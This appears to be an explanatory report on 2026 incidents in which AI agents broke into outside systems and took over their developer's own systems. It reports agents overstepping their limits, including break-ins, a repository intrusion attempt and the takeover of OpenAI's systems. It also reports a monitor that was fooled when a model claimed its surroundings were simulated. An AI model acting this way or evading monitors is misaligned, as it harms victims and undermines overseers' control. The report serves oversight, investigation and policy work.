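But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate. Its reviewers had become better at finding this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the estimate, and a monitor that pages staff constantly would catch almost anything. A page would not have been enough by itself either, as the June alert showed.

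Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model had wrongly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. This is a good reason to check what an agent connects to as well as what it writes.

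OpenAI also plans to plant tripwires. In the bakery exercise, the tester could leave a fake password on the payroll machine and set an alarm to go off if anyone used it. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to use it, so false alarms should be rare.

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, METR reported in October. AISI found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers should therefore retest their monitoring with each new model.

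### The case for outside investigators

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies, so no outsider has published an assessment of why staff let the June run continue. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents.

On 28 July, before its visits to OpenAI began, METR set out what a proper investigation would involve. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that developers should keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already counted 44 such incidents in a study of four leading developers published in May, so it considers the problem much wider than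 one attack.

An investigation should establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. It should also trace the behaviour to its source in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. It is especially important that outsiders assess the remedies, because a developer that wants to resume work has an interest in concluding that they work.

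METR's two agreements differ considerably in how much of this they allow.

| What METR wants | OpenAI's Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July onwards | Wide access, including to runs from outside the period of the incidents |
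| The ability to run the models | Not the internal model behind most of the attack | Part of the review that Anthropic proposed in July |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |

METR also wants to search training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. Ideally, researchers would remove parts of the data and retrain a model to see what changed, but that would be expensive and require a developer's full cooperation.

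Critics said that the team at OpenAI was too small and its questions too narrow. They also objected that the agreed dates left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and that the investigators had to rely on one of the models involved to read the transcripts. Some said the work was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite anyone back.

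The complaints about scope are convincing. The last one goes too far, because METR contradicted OpenAI about the agents' main motive. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data after they pointed out gaps. Still, an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful, as METR has acknowledged.

Some critics would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses, so people can learn from failures before anyone gets hurt. Under such a system, an agent's failed attempt to break into OpenAI's repository on 8 May, two months before the attack, would have been worth reporting. Anthropic's agreement comes closer to what METR asked for, but METR had published no findings from it by late November.

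### Legal duties to report

California has the most specific US rule for these cases. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings, a policy research institute. Developers must also state in the report whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the act published by Counsel Stack. A developer therefore can't avoid reporting merely by keeping a model unreleased.

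The legal definition of an incident is much narrower than the everyday one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have injured anyone, so they don't seem to qualify on that ground, though other grounds in the law might apply.

The 15-day reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic couldn't have been required to report in April an incident it found in July, and a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor.

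The public can't obtain these reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). State legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the emergency office will publish its own report on the incidents it hears about.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has issued a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI has filed a report about the German wiki.

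But The Next Web points out that the duty begins only when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the duty may not have covered it. That would be a serious gap, because developers run their riskiest tests on their newest and least understood models before release. The duty may still have covered part of the attack, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, ran a small share of the agents.

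In the UK, AISI works with developers by agreement, but UK and EU data-protection law requires organisations to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. This duty usually falls on the organisation that held the data, which in these cases is the victim. A victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't report it until the developer gets in touch.

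US officials have used their general powers to investigate. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. Officials with subpoena powers can demand documents that METR had to request, including records of the decision on 27 June. But they can investigate only the incidents they hear about, and in 2026 they learned of most of those only after a developer disclosed them.
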